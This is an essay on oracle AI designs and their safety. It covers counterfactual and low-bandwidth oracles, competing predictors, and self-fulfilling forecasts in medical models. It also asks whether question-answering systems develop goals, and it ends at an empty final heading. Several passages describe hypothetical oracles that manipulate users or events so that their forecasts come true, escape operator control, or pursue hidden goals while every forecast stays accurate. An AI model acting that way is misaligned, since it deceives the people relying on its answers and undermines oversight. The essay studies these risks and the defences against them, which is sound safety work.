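Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "counterfactual oracle", whose reward doesn't depend on the influence of its answers. Each answer is handled in one of two ways, chosen at random. Usually the operators give the oracle a reward of zero, shut it down and then read the answer. Occasionally there is what they call an erasure event, in which the answer is hidden from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. They also propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers.

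Let F be the quantity in question, such as the company's profit, and o the oracle's answer. E is the event that nobody reads the answer, and I_E equals 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't. If S is a proper scoring rule under which higher scores are better, the reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o).

The oracle earns nothing unless E happens, so its expected reward is

𝔼(R) = P(E) × 𝔼(S(F, o) | E),

where 𝔼 stands for an expected value. The operators set P(E), the probability of an erasure, and the answer doesn't affect it. Nor does the answer affect F when E happens, because nobody has read it. What remains is an ordinary forecasting problem like predicting the rain, and a proper scoring rule makes the expected value the best answer:

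o = 𝔼(F | E).

In the example, the company makes 6 when nobody reads the forecast, so the best answer is 6. An answer of 10.5 would come true if people read it, but the oracle would get no reward for that. If nobody read it, the answer would be off by 4.5, for a squared error of 20.25.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits without a published forecast ranged from 0 to 25. A small neural network received only the company's identity and learned only from erasure events. Its error fell to zero on unread answers but not on published ones, because publishing a correct forecast of what a company would earn without publication raises its profit by 30%. A company that would have made 25 makes 32.5. If all the companies come up equally often, the average squared error for published answers should stay at about 19, however long the training lasts.

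The experiment illustrates the difference between the two kinds of answer well, but it is a weak test of safety. The experimenters wrote the rule for the companies' profits, and a network this simple couldn't have planned to influence anyone. The network would have learned the same numbers from any collection of cases in which nobody had published a forecast.

### What the design costs

The automatic system can only score what it can measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answers will be useful only if someone tries the treatment and records the result whenever an erasure happens. This requirement rules out many vague questions, and many precise ones that nobody would pay to check.

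The oracle also learns slowly. If the operators hide 1% of answers, it must answer about 100,000 questions to learn from 1,000 of them, and a question about profits three months from now takes three months to score. Hiding more answers speeds up learning but leaves people without an answer more often. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow operators to ask many questions at once and hide all the answers, but the results would all come from the same period and might share its peculiarities.

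A counterfactual oracle's answer describes a world in which nobody read it. This can be what people need from a warning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. Suppose the oracle predicts 10,000 deaths in an epidemic and health officials respond by preventing most of them. The prediction was useful, and the lower number of deaths doesn't show that it was wrong. But to plan hospital beds, the officials also needed to know how many people would die after they responded, which the prediction didn't cover.

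An oracle can affect the world even when nobody reads its answer. Investors who are used to a forecast every morning may become alarmed when none appears, and 𝔼(F | E) includes the effect of their alarm. Or they may ask another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first may then predict how people will react to the second one's answer.

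Suppose that the profit rule applies and two firms each run a counterfactual oracle, hide its answers at different random times, and publish the rest. When the first firm hides its answer, investors still read the second firm's answer of 6, and the company makes 7.8, so the first oracle learns to answer 7.8. The second oracle learns from the first in the same way, and their answers rise to 10.5, the number the design was supposed to avoid, even though neither oracle was ever rewarded for an answer that people read. The firms could prevent this by hiding their answers at the same time, but they would have to know about each other and agree to do it.

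### A training method and a diagram

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the counterfactual oracle in terms of online supervised learning, a familiar kind of machine learning. In supervised learning, trainers give a system cases with known outcomes and adjust it to predict those outcomes. "Online" means they keep doing this with new cases while people are using the system. In these terms, an erasure is the random selection of a case for training. Wei Dai connects this to an earlier proposal by Paul Christiano for systems that imitate human judgement.

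Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains what random selection adds to ordinary training. A fixed collection of old cases gradually stops resembling the cases people ask about, and it may contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Christiano proposes that trainers keep choosing new cases at random from those the system is handling, but only after it has responded. The system therefore can't tell which answers will be checked. If it could, it might learn to be accurate only on those.

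Everitt and colleagues analyse the design with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what and special symbols mark the system's decision and its reward. By their definition, a system has an incentive to control something if being able to control it would raise the highest reward the system could expect. To find such incentives with their theorem, one deletes from the diagram any information that couldn't improve the decision, then looks for a path of arrows from the thing in question to the reward. An incentive is possible only if there is such a path, and whether it actually arises then depends on the particular probabilities and rewards.

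In an ordinary question-answering system, people read the answer and act on it, so the answer affects the world. The world also affects the reward, which depends on whether the answer turns out to be correct. The system may therefore have both an incentive to influence the world and a way to do it. The counterfactual oracle always breaks one of these two links. When people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens in the world. When they don't read it, the answer can't affect the world.

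Such an analysis is only as accurate as its diagram, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may find routes that their designers left out. They mention a demonstration in which the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game made the game run arbitrary code, which a system could in principle use to change its own score. If a counterfactual oracle could tamper with the machine that scores hidden answers, the diagram would need another arrow from the oracle's answer to its reward.

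Holtman suggests a version in which the operators never hide a real answer. The system works out which answer would score best in an imagined world where people only ever see a blank screen, and displays that answer in the real world. This requires it to predict what people would do after seeing a blank screen, but its records contain no examples of this. Holtman suggests that it could learn from times when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them just as little about the current one. That should work where such cases are common and people behave normally in them, but it won't show how people react when they expect a forecast and don't get one.

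### Making predictors compete

People can also ask the system what would happen under each action they might take in response. Each forecast is conditional on one action, so the choice between actions can't make it wrong. Hudson points out that this creates a new problem, because the forecasts can still influence which action people choose.

Hudson illustrates the problem with an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose a firm is choosing between project A, which has a 50% chance of success, and project B, which has a 25% chance. The predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens under the chosen project. If it reports both chances honestly, the firm chooses A, and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance and reports B's chance honestly, the firm chooses B, and the expected score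 improves to −0.56 because B's likely failure is easier to predict. Nobody can detect the lie from the results, because the firm never tries A.

Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and score each by how much it beats the others. With two, each predictor's score is its own logarithmic score minus its rival's. A predictor no longer gains by steering the firm towards a more predictable project, because that helps both predictors equally. The firm judges each project by the more favourable forecast. If one predictor falsely claims that A has a 20% chance and the other honestly reports 50%, the firm chooses A, and the liar can expect to score 0.22 below zero while its rival scores 0.22 above. If both lied, either could gain by switching to the truth.

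Hudson proves that under these rules the firm always chooses the best project once no predictor can gain by changing its forecasts. He also proves that no other kind of scoring rule can achieve this without building in a preference between outcomes, so this kind of honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities, which real ones won't. They also don't guarantee accurate forecasts for the projects the firm turns down, unless the firm chooses partly at random.

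He tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a training method that deliberately rewarded models for influencing the choice. Models without competition became very accurate about the actions people took, but their forecasts across all actions got worse, and users stopped benefiting from further training. With competition, forecasts across all actions and users' results both kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than retraining the model in a setting where its forecasts had no influence. The results are encouraging, but nobody yet knows whether they would hold with real data.

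The method also depends on how specifically people describe their options. In one of Hudson's examples, a professor asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what he would order. A forecast that he won't enjoy one of them could lead him to order something cheap there, which would make the forecast come true. Asking about each dish separately would prevent this, and Hudson shows that the number of comparisons needn't grow much even when the list of options is very long.

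## Can a prediction tell people what to do?

Suppose a doctor asks an oracle how patients do with and without a certain drug, and it answers accurately. She may still not know whether to prescribe it. The answer about patients who take the drug describes people other doctors chose to give it to, but she needs to know what would happen if she gave it to this patient.

Statisticians write P(Y | T) for the probability of an outcome Y among people who received treatment T. They write P(Y | do(T)) for the probability of Y if someone intervenes to give the treatment, regardless of who would normally receive it. The two probabilities can differ a lot. In an invented example of 1,000 patients, half have a severe form of a disease, and doctors give a drug mostly to those patients.

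| Patients | Number | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, took the drug | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Severe, no drug | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild, took the drug | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Mild, no drug | 400 | 320 (80%) |

Of the 500 patients who took the drug, 290 recovered, or 58%. Of the 500 who didn't, 350 recovered, or 70%. The drug looks harmful, although it helps both kinds of patient. If doctors gave it to everyone, 70% would recover, and if they gave it to nobody, 55% would. To get these figures, one weights each group by its share of all patients, instead of its share of those who took the drug. If z stands for severity, the formula is

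P(Y | do(T)) = Σ P(Y | T, z) × P(z),

where the sum runs over the severe and mild groups.

The calculation only works if somebody recorded severity. If doctors at a second hospital tossed a coin to decide who got the drug, and the drug really did lower the recovery rate from 70% to 58%, files listing only the drug and the outcome would look the same at both hospitals. An oracle with only these files could forecast recoveries equally well at both, but couldn't tell which hospital should stop using the drug.

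An oracle also trained on medical textbooks might infer that doctors give the drug to sicker patients, and correct for this. But a good score on the hospital's files wouldn't show that it had made the correction, because a forecast of 58% for patients who take the drug scores well on those files.

### Records of past care

Real medical models have produced misleading figures of this kind. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses PREDICT, a model that estimates people's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease and was developed from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model gives a risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry from yes to no lowers the estimate to 8%. This is surely no reason for her to stop taking the medication. Earlier episodes of high blood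 pressure, which the model leaves out, probably led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raised patients' risk.

Leaving treatment out of a model doesn't solve the problem. The developers of a pneumonia model hoped to find patients whose risk of death was low enough for doctors to treat them safely at home. The model put patients with asthma in this group, but they had tended to survive because hospitals had given them intensive care. Van Geloven and colleagues describe such a forecast as a risk "under current care". It can help a hospital plan its beds, but it doesn't show what would happen if the care changed.

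Another approach is to use only the records of people who received the treatment. A review of models for patients on heart-lung machines found that all 58 studies did this, although 11 aimed to help doctors decide whom to put on the machine. Those patients' records can't show how they would have done without it.

Adding more information to a predictive model can make it a worse guide to what to do. A model based on the records of over 17 million British adults gave smokers a lower risk of dying from covid-19 than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so it may have attributed some of the harm of smoking to the disease. The researchers had warned against interpreting their results as cause and effect, but policy-makers in France nearly excluded smokers from measures to protect vulnerable people.

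A user can read such a model's forecasts as the effects of treatment only under three strict conditions. The other information in the model must account for whatever influences both who gets treated and how they fare. That information must not include consequences of the treatment. And how people came to be in the data must not have created a link between treatment and outcome, which could happen if the data came from an app that mostly attracted certain kinds of people.

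A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so P(Y | T) and P(Y | do(T)) are the same. But trials are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore also recommend methods for estimating causal effects from ordinary records, though these depend on assumptions that the records alone usually can't confirm.

### An accurate forecast that costs lives

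*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that using a prediction model can harm patients, and that this harm can make the model appear more accurate. In its hypothetical case, a hospital wants to spare people with end-stage cancer from unnecessary radiotherapy, which has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

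Suppose that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it, while 70% of those with slow-growing tumours survive either way. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model correctly learned to forecast 40% and 70%. Under the new rule, only patients with a 70% forecast get radiotherapy, which doesn't improve their survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated, and 20 more of every 100 die within six months.

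Medical researchers often judge a model by its discrimination, which is how well its forecasts separate people who survive from people who don't. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If there are equal numbers of fast-growing and slow-growing tumours, the results are:

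| Policy | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, slow-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 40% | 70% | 0.65 |
| Treat only patients with good forecasts | 20% | 70% | 0.75 |

The model's AUC rises because the patients it predicted would do badly now do even worse. Retraining it on the new results wouldn't help, because it would then forecast 20% for patients with fast-growing tumours. That forecast would be accurate for patients nobody treats, and it would give the hospital even less reason to treat them. It would be a fixed point, like a prediction of a bank run that causes one.

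Doctors sometimes use forecasts to decide how aggressively to treat a patient. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook. Aggressive treatment may really be futile for those patients, so using the score this way doesn't necessarily harm them, but we can't determine whether it does from the score's accuracy.

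### What the theorem covers

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that some models will harm patients while their AUC stays the same or rises. They assume that the treatment, the outcome and the feature the model uses each have only two values, such as fast and slow growth. They also assume that the old policy treated either everyone or nobody, that the new one treats only the group whose forecast is above some threshold, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

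In the radiotherapy case, the AUC can't fall as long as treatment doesn't reduce survival in either group and neither survival nor death is certain in either group. If the patients who lose the treatment would have benefited from it, the policy also harms them. This is true no matter how accurate the model was on the old records. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that such harm didn't require unusually strong treatment effects, and that the AUC could rise by more than 0.1.

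A beneficial policy can look like a failure. Suppose the hospital had treated nobody, so the model forecast survival of 20% and 70%, with an AUC of 0.75. The hospital then starts treating the patients with poor forecasts. Twenty more of every hundred of these patients survive, and the AUC falls to 0.65. Anyone who monitored only the AUC might scrap the policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that guidance from American and European regulators on monitoring medical AI mostly concerns predictive performance.

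Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed, but not whether patients were better or worse off. After the hospital stops treating fast-growing tumours, patients with a 40% forecast survive only 20% of the time. Calibration also fails under the beneficial policy, because patients with a 20% forecast now survive 40% of the time.

A second theorem concerns a model that was calibrated on the old records and that the hospital now uses to treat one group but not the other. The model stays calibrated only if, in each group, either the treatment didn't change or the change made no difference to the outcome. This is because each group's forecast matched its old survival rate, so it can match the new rate only if the two rates are the same. If a model is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it, then using it hasn't changed the outcome it predicts.

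Such a model can still be useful for treatment decisions, contrary to what van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude, because the theorem only rules out a benefit in the outcome that the model forecasts. Suppose the hospital that treated everyone instead stops treating the slow-growing tumours. Survival stays at 40% and 70% and the model stays calibrated, but half the patients avoid the side effects of a treatment that wasn't helping them, as the hospital intended.

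They leave more realistic settings to later work, such as hospitals that treated some patients but not others in the past, or models that use many features. But one example is enough to show that a good AUC doesn't make a policy safe. The best test they suggest is to give the model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then compare their patients' outcomes. Comparing a hospital before and after it adopts the model is less reliable, because other things may have changed at the same time.

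### Rewarding forecasts for options nobody chose

Developers could ask an oracle to forecast what would happen under each option, rather than rely on old records, and reward it once the outcome is known. But only the forecast for the chosen option gets tested, so an oracle can earn a higher reward by making a better option look worse than it is, as in the example of projects A and B.

Othman and Sandholm, who devised that example, proved in 2010 that the problem is general. If the decision maker picks an option by a fixed rule, without any element of chance, no method of scoring a single expert can ensure that forecasting honestly for every option is the expert's uniquely best strategy.

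The same problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts in such a market forecast what would happen under each option, and each earns a reward for improving on the previous forecast. Forecasts for the rejected options don't count. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current market forecast is a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last expert to take part agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3.

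If she says so, the company will choose wind, and she will score nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company will choose solar, the worse investment, and she can expect a positive score (2/9 under a squared-error rule) for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues show how to remove this incentive by sometimes choosing at random. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and the decision maker divides the expert's score by the chance that the chosen option had. If S(a) is the expected score for the forecast about option a, and R(a) is the chance of choosing a, the overall expected score is

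Σ R(a) × S(a) ÷ R(a) = Σ S(a).

The extra weight given to options that are less likely to be chosen offsets their lower chance of being scored, so the expert does best by giving an honest forecast for every option. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If every question might be marked, and the less likely ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

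The lottery also deals with the problem of the hospital's records, because it is in effect a small, ongoing randomised trial. Patients who receive a treatment by chance aren't systematically sicker than others.

But somebody has to receive the option with the worse forecast. Suppose a hospital withholds radiotherapy from a random 5% of patients with fast-growing tumours. With the invented survival rates of 40% and 20%, this causes one extra death for every 100 patients. Lowering the share to 1% reduces this to one extra death for every 500 patients, but the hospital then has to multiply the score for an untreated patient by 100 instead of 20. A few unusual cases could then dominate the oracle's total score. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) also warns that small probabilities can expose the decision maker to large losses in the worst case.

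Hospitals accept random choice between treatments in trials when they don't know which is better. Choosing at random is much harder to justify once a reliable oracle has told them which is better. Chen and colleagues themselves doubt that people would believe a decision maker who promised to carry out options she expected to go badly.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* suggests asking experts to forecast a proxy for the outcome and then choosing without a lottery. How well this works presumably depends on how closely the proxy follows the outcome people care about. Making predictors compete, as Hudson proposed, also avoids the lottery.

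All these methods become more complicated if the expert cares which option wins. A surgeon might forecast good results from surgery because she wants to operate. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) notes that earlier work on decision markets assumed that experts had no such interest. Chen and colleagues describe one remedy, compensating the expert for what she loses when the decision goes against her wishes. But the decision maker has to know what the expert wants in order to set the right amount.

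### Paying for a recommendation

A company could also ask an expert what to do instead of asking her for forecasts. If it offers her a share of the profit, she will want to recommend the more profitable investment, and the company can follow her advice every time. Chen and colleagues prove that suitable payments exist for a wide range of preferences, including a preference for the highest expected profit. The expert doesn't need to know the company's preferences, because the payments reflect them.

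The method works with only one expert, and the company learns little about the option it turned down. A more serious problem for an oracle is that it would be rewarded for how things turn out instead of for its accuracy. This would push it to choose answers for their effects, which an oracle's designers usually want to avoid.

The company also has to know what it wants before it can set the payments. That is easy when the only possible outcomes are a profit and a loss, but a hospital would have to decide how much a month of life is worth compared with a month of nausea, and patients disagree about that.

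### Does an advisor need to know human values?

In *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, Muehlhauser (2012) took this difficulty much further and claimed that an advisor is as hard to build as an AI that shares human values. LessWrong's entry makes a similar argument about oracles with their own goals. Such a system could have a large effect on the world through its answers alone, so it would need a full specification of human values to be safe. But anyone who could write that specification could build an AI with those values and wouldn't need the oracle.

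Advice could go wrong without such knowledge. If a hospital asks for the plan with the highest six-month survival, the system might recommend keeping patients sedated and on machines. That plan would meet the request, but hardly anyone would want it.

One reply is that the system could forecast the outcome of each option and leave people to rank the outcomes. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* presents Karnofsky's example of Google Maps, which compares possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can ignore it.

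Decision theory makes the same division of labour. The expected value of an action a is

Σ P(y | do(a)) × U(y),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y, and U(y) is how much the person deciding values each one. An oracle could supply the probabilities without knowing anything about U.

A patient with a fast-growing tumour might have a 40% chance of living six months with radiotherapy and a 20% chance without it. In the simple case where she cares only about surviving those months and how she feels if she does, she should choose treatment if six months with the side effects are worth more than half as much to her as six months without them. Another patient with the same forecasts could reasonably refuse because she minds the side effects more. The oracle can make these forecasts without information about either patient's preferences.

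This answer works well when there are few options and people know which outcomes they care about. It is weaker when somebody has to choose what to forecast. Any medical treatment has countless consequences, and a report on all of them would be useless. If the oracle reports survival and side effects but leaves out that the treatment usually makes patients infertile, a patient may make a choice she regrets. It can safely leave out the treatment's effect on the hospital's electricity bill. A system that picks which consequences to mention needs some idea of what matters to people.

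The same applies when there are too many options to read through. Google Maps can show just a few routes because it has already scored the others, partly on distance and likely traffic. Those criteria ignore some drivers' preference for a scenic road. An oracle that searched a million possible drugs would also need a criterion for choosing a shortlist, and people could rank only the drugs on that list.

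But none of this requires a full specification of human values. A rough list of common concerns covers most medical decisions, and a patient can ask about anything the list leaves out. Human doctors give useful advice without a complete theory of what is good for their patients. People could also write the criteria for a shortlist themselves and change them if the results look wrong.

Muehlhauser's argument is stronger for plans that are too complicated for people to follow, like some of those for protecting the diamond in the vault. People can't ask about a side effect they would never think of, and a search for the plan that scores best on the listed concerns may find one that does badly on something missing from the list. So having a system forecast consequences while people rank the options works much better for two cancer treatments than for a million plans to reorganise a health service.

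## Does a system that only answers have goals of its own?

Leaving patients to rank the outcomes works only if the system that forecasts those outcomes doesn't favour one. It is easy to see why a surgeon might favour surgery, but less obvious why a machine built only to answer questions would have goals of its own.

### The argument that oracles are agents

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky replied to people who thought that an oracle wouldn't need goals. His argument starts from how unlikely it is to get a good answer by chance. Suppose a doctor asks which of 20 patients will recover, and their records contain enough information to work it out. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to write "yes" or "no" beside 20 names, and only one is entirely correct. A system that regularly prints the correct list must be selecting it from all the others. Yudkowsky calls a process that reliably hits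 such a small target an optimisation process, and the smaller the target, the more powerful he considers the process.

Before it answers, the system must choose which information to acquire, which parts of it matter and which method to use. Yudkowsky expected a very capable oracle to have improved its own program too. A goal of answering questions therefore leads to subgoals, such as finding efficient methods, writing better code and getting missing information. Yudkowsky thought people overlook this because answering feels effortless to them. A woman who glances at her watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything, but she had to learn to turn her head as a baby and earn the money for the watch.

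Finally, these subgoals could give the system reasons to act on the outside world. More computers would help it answer hard questions, and control over events would make them easier to predict. For example, a hospital ward's recoveries would be easy to forecast if no patient ever recovered. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) attributes a version of this point to Bostrom, who noted that an oracle could make questions easier by simplifying or controlling the world, or by manipulating its users into asking easy ones. Writers on AI risk make the same argument about nearly every goal, because staying switched on and having more resources would help with most of them.

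Yudkowsky claimed that getting a powerful optimiser to only answer questions, in the way its programmers meant, is a hard problem in itself, though he didn't conclude that nobody could build an oracle. Some people had suggested making the system treat any effect on the world other than its answers as infinitely bad. But a running computer always has other effects, so every option would be infinitely bad and the system would have no basis for choosing between them.

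### Fitting the answer or changing the world

Something has to select an oracle's answers, but it needn't be the oracle itself. For an oracle that forecasts recoveries on a hospital ward, the training program does much of the selecting when it adjusts the oracle to reduce its errors. The trained oracle might be a fixed formula that turns patients' records into a number without searching for anything.

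Even a program that searches for solutions may have no goals for the world. In *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019), Joar Skalse distinguished systems that solve an optimisation problem from systems that optimise their environment. A route planner that searches for the shortest way to the hospital is the first kind. It would be the second kind if it persuaded the council to build a shorter road.

Opponents of Yudkowsky's argument accept that developers select an oracle for accuracy, but deny that the oracle must therefore prefer a world in which it is accurate. Let S(a, w) be the score for answer a when the world is in state w. A system that only fits its answer to the world looks for the a with the highest

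S(a, w),

and takes w as given. A system that prefers a world in which it is accurate looks for the a with the highest

S(a, w(a)),

where w(a) is the state of the world after people receive that answer. If the ward's oracle expects about 70 recoveries, a system that takes w as given prints 70. A system that counts w(a) might print whatever would lead doctors to abandon treatment, if that made the number of recoveries easier to predict.

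Developers who want accuracy could build either system and not know which one they have. When answers can't affect the outcome, w(a) equals w, so the two systems give identical answers. A perfect record on such questions is therefore no evidence that a system would refrain from using its answers to influence outcomes once it could.

A commenter on *Two senses of “optimizer”* objected that any solver is a physical machine, so it always acts on the world, and that it could come to optimise its environment through side effects or because its task gradually widened. A reply denied that the distinction depends on a sharp boundary between program and world. This seems right, since a computer that warms the room while calculating a route doesn't choose the route in order to warm the room.

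*Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* applies the distinction to language models. It suggests that any search inside one would be for the word that best meets some criterion, not for a way to change the world, and predicts that oracles will be safe if developers train them on data collected beforehand. *Tools versus agents* is less optimistic, warning that developers may have to give a superintelligent tool goals at some stage in producing it, and would then have to be sure they had removed them. Yudkowsky's argument gives a good reason to look for goals in a powerful oracle, but it doesn't show that every such oracle would have them.

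### Is research on oracles worth doing?

Some critics think this dispute hardly matters, because developers will build agents anyway. They argue that agents are faster and more capable than oracles, so building them will always be profitable and an agreement to build only oracles would be very hard to keep. Steve Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, attributed this argument to Gwern and replied that it supports the opposite conclusion.

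Byrnes argued that however safe an AI people manage to build, somebody will be able to build a more powerful and less safe one, so people will have to agree to stop somewhere. Oracles seemed to him a good place to stop because they could already provide new technology and better advice. A rule that a general AI may only put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside inspectors might be able to check it, whereas a limit on an agent's impact would be vague. He also thought that turning an oracle into a dangerous agent would take more work than disabling an agent's safeguards, though he wasn't sure how much more. If the first oracle was too weak, people could ask it how to design a better one.

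Commenters doubted that the rule would hold. Companies and governments have strong reasons to stop waiting for human decisions, as in high-frequency trading, where people are too slow. Since nobody knows where narrow AI ends and general AI begins, a company could also claim that its new system was still narrow and that the rule didn't apply.

Byrnes said he had low confidence in the essay, and in 2022 he added that it contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking. He had also assumed from the start that developers would find a way to make oracles honest and not manipulative. His essay therefore gives a reason to work on that problem but no evidence that it can be solved. A rule about pixels limits how an oracle can act, but a system with bad goals could obey the rule and still pursue those goals through what it displayed.

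### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs don't require the oracle to have good goals. The researchers assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping its operators' control would earn it more reward than anything else, and that at least one possible answer would lead to its release. A design that is safe under these assumptions should also be safe if the oracle turns out to be weaker or better behaved. To address the risk of escape, the counterfactual oracle gets no reward for answers that people read. To exclude the dangerous answer, the low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its operators consider safe. In the strictest version, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

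An answer chosen from a list of n options carries at most log₂(n) bits of information, so "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit and a choice from 32 answers carries at most five. This limits what an oracle can reveal, in addition to the limit its data impose. For free-form answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing only shorter ones. They give no method for making that estimate, and one is hard to imagine.

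Several short answers can add up to a long one. The oracle's reward must therefore depend only on its current answer, or it might give a series of individually harmless answers that are harmful together. Using two oracles creates the same problem. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to five bits, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. They would have checked the 32 possible messages from each oracle, but not the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations.

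One oracle might choose from a list of 32 drugs and another from a list of 32 daily doses. Even if every drug is safe at some dose and every dose is safe for some drug, some of the 1,024 pairs may be unsafe. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the two oracles only if the operators can verify and reward the first one's answer before they run the second.

People read every answer from a low-bandwidth oracle, so its answers can also influence the facts. It works best on questions that Armstrong and O'Rourke call "top answer preserving". If R(o′) is the reward for answer o′, L is the list and ∅ is a blank answer, a question is top answer preserving when

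argmax 𝔼(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax 𝔼(R(o′)),

where both sides range over the answers in L. In words, the answer that would be best if the oracle said nothing is still the best one when it speaks.

For example, suppose three companies' shares would rise by 8%, 5% and 2% next week if the oracle gave no answer. The oracle earns 1 for naming the company whose shares rise most, ½ for the middle one and 0 for the last. If investors respond by buying the named company's shares and add 2 percentage points to its rise, naming the second company would bring it to only 7%, so the oracle does best by naming the first. If being named adds 7 points instead, even the third company reaches 9% and comes top. Every answer then earns the full reward, because the oracle's answer determines which company comes top instead of predicting it.

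The list can also help with questions whose answers are hard to score. To find out which research project is most likely to succeed, operators could fund the one the oracle names and another they pick at random, then reward the oracle based on how much better its choice turned out. They wouldn't need to define success in advance, as long as they could recognise it.

Users get less information in exchange for this safety. Picking one drug from a list of a million takes only about 20 bits, but nobody can check a million entries by hand, and the list can't include a drug that no one has thought of. Explaining why a drug works takes far more than 20 bits. The design suits a hospital choosing between a few treatments it already understands, but it is of little use to a researcher looking for a new idea.

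Even a yes-or-no answer can do a lot of harm, for example when a hospital asks whether to close its emergency department. Shortening the list of permitted answers reduces how many different things an oracle can bring about, but doesn't limit how bad each of them could be. The operators therefore have to consider what people would do after reading each answer, as well as whether the words look harmless. If they do this well, the most harm an oracle with bad goals can do is to choose the worst answer on the list.

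### Training without a stake in the outcome

LawZero hopes to prevent bad goals from forming. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, which all come in degrees. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. The low-bandwidth oracle has very few affordances. LawZero would restrict affordances too, but it mainly aims to combine high intelligence with as little goal-directedness as possible.

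The argument that the Scientist AI Predictor has no goals of its own is based on where its training starts and what it aims for. The Predictor starts as a network with random settings, which are very unlikely to produce the coordinated choices that pursuing a goal requires. Training aims for the ideal reasoner's probabilities, which don't favour any outcome. The remaining possibility is that training gives the Predictor goals somewhere between the start and the target.

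Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be consequence-invariant. Nothing in the process may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor based on the actual or expected effects of people using its answers. This forbids rewarding the Predictor when patients recover. It also forbids testing several versions in use and keeping the one with the fewest errors, because that version may have reduced its errors by influencing events. The data stay fixed throughout a training run. Developers can add any effects they later observe to the data for a new run, as ordinary records.

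The Predictor still has to forecast the effects of answers, including its own. Developers handle this by supplying the answer themselves and asking, for example, how likely a bank run would be if the Predictor announced a 60% chance of one. If several announcements would each prove accurate, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how to make sure the Predictor evaluates these hypothetical cases accurately.

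An example from Bengio and colleagues shows why rewarding accuracy isn't enough to rule out hidden goals. A counter moves one step left or right each turn, and the chance that it moves right is whatever the Predictor announces, provided it is between 25% and 75%. A Predictor with the hidden aim of bringing the counter to position 10 could announce 75% when the counter was left of 10 and 25% when it was right of 10. All its forecasts would be correct, and the counter would drift to 10.

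The formal definition of consequence invariance excludes this behaviour by symmetry. If nothing in the evidence distinguishes left from right, the forecast for moving right from position 3 must equal the forecast for moving left from position −3. The steering Predictor gives a 75% chance of moving right from both positions, so it violates the definition. The definition would still allow a Predictor to steer the counter to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

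A half-trained Predictor rarely has this symmetry, because its errors are lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose the rule on the training process, which must treat a Predictor and its mirror image alike. They concede that this is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. They also have not yet worked out exactly how the formal rule relates to the plain requirement that consequences never serve as a training signal.

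### Withholding an answer

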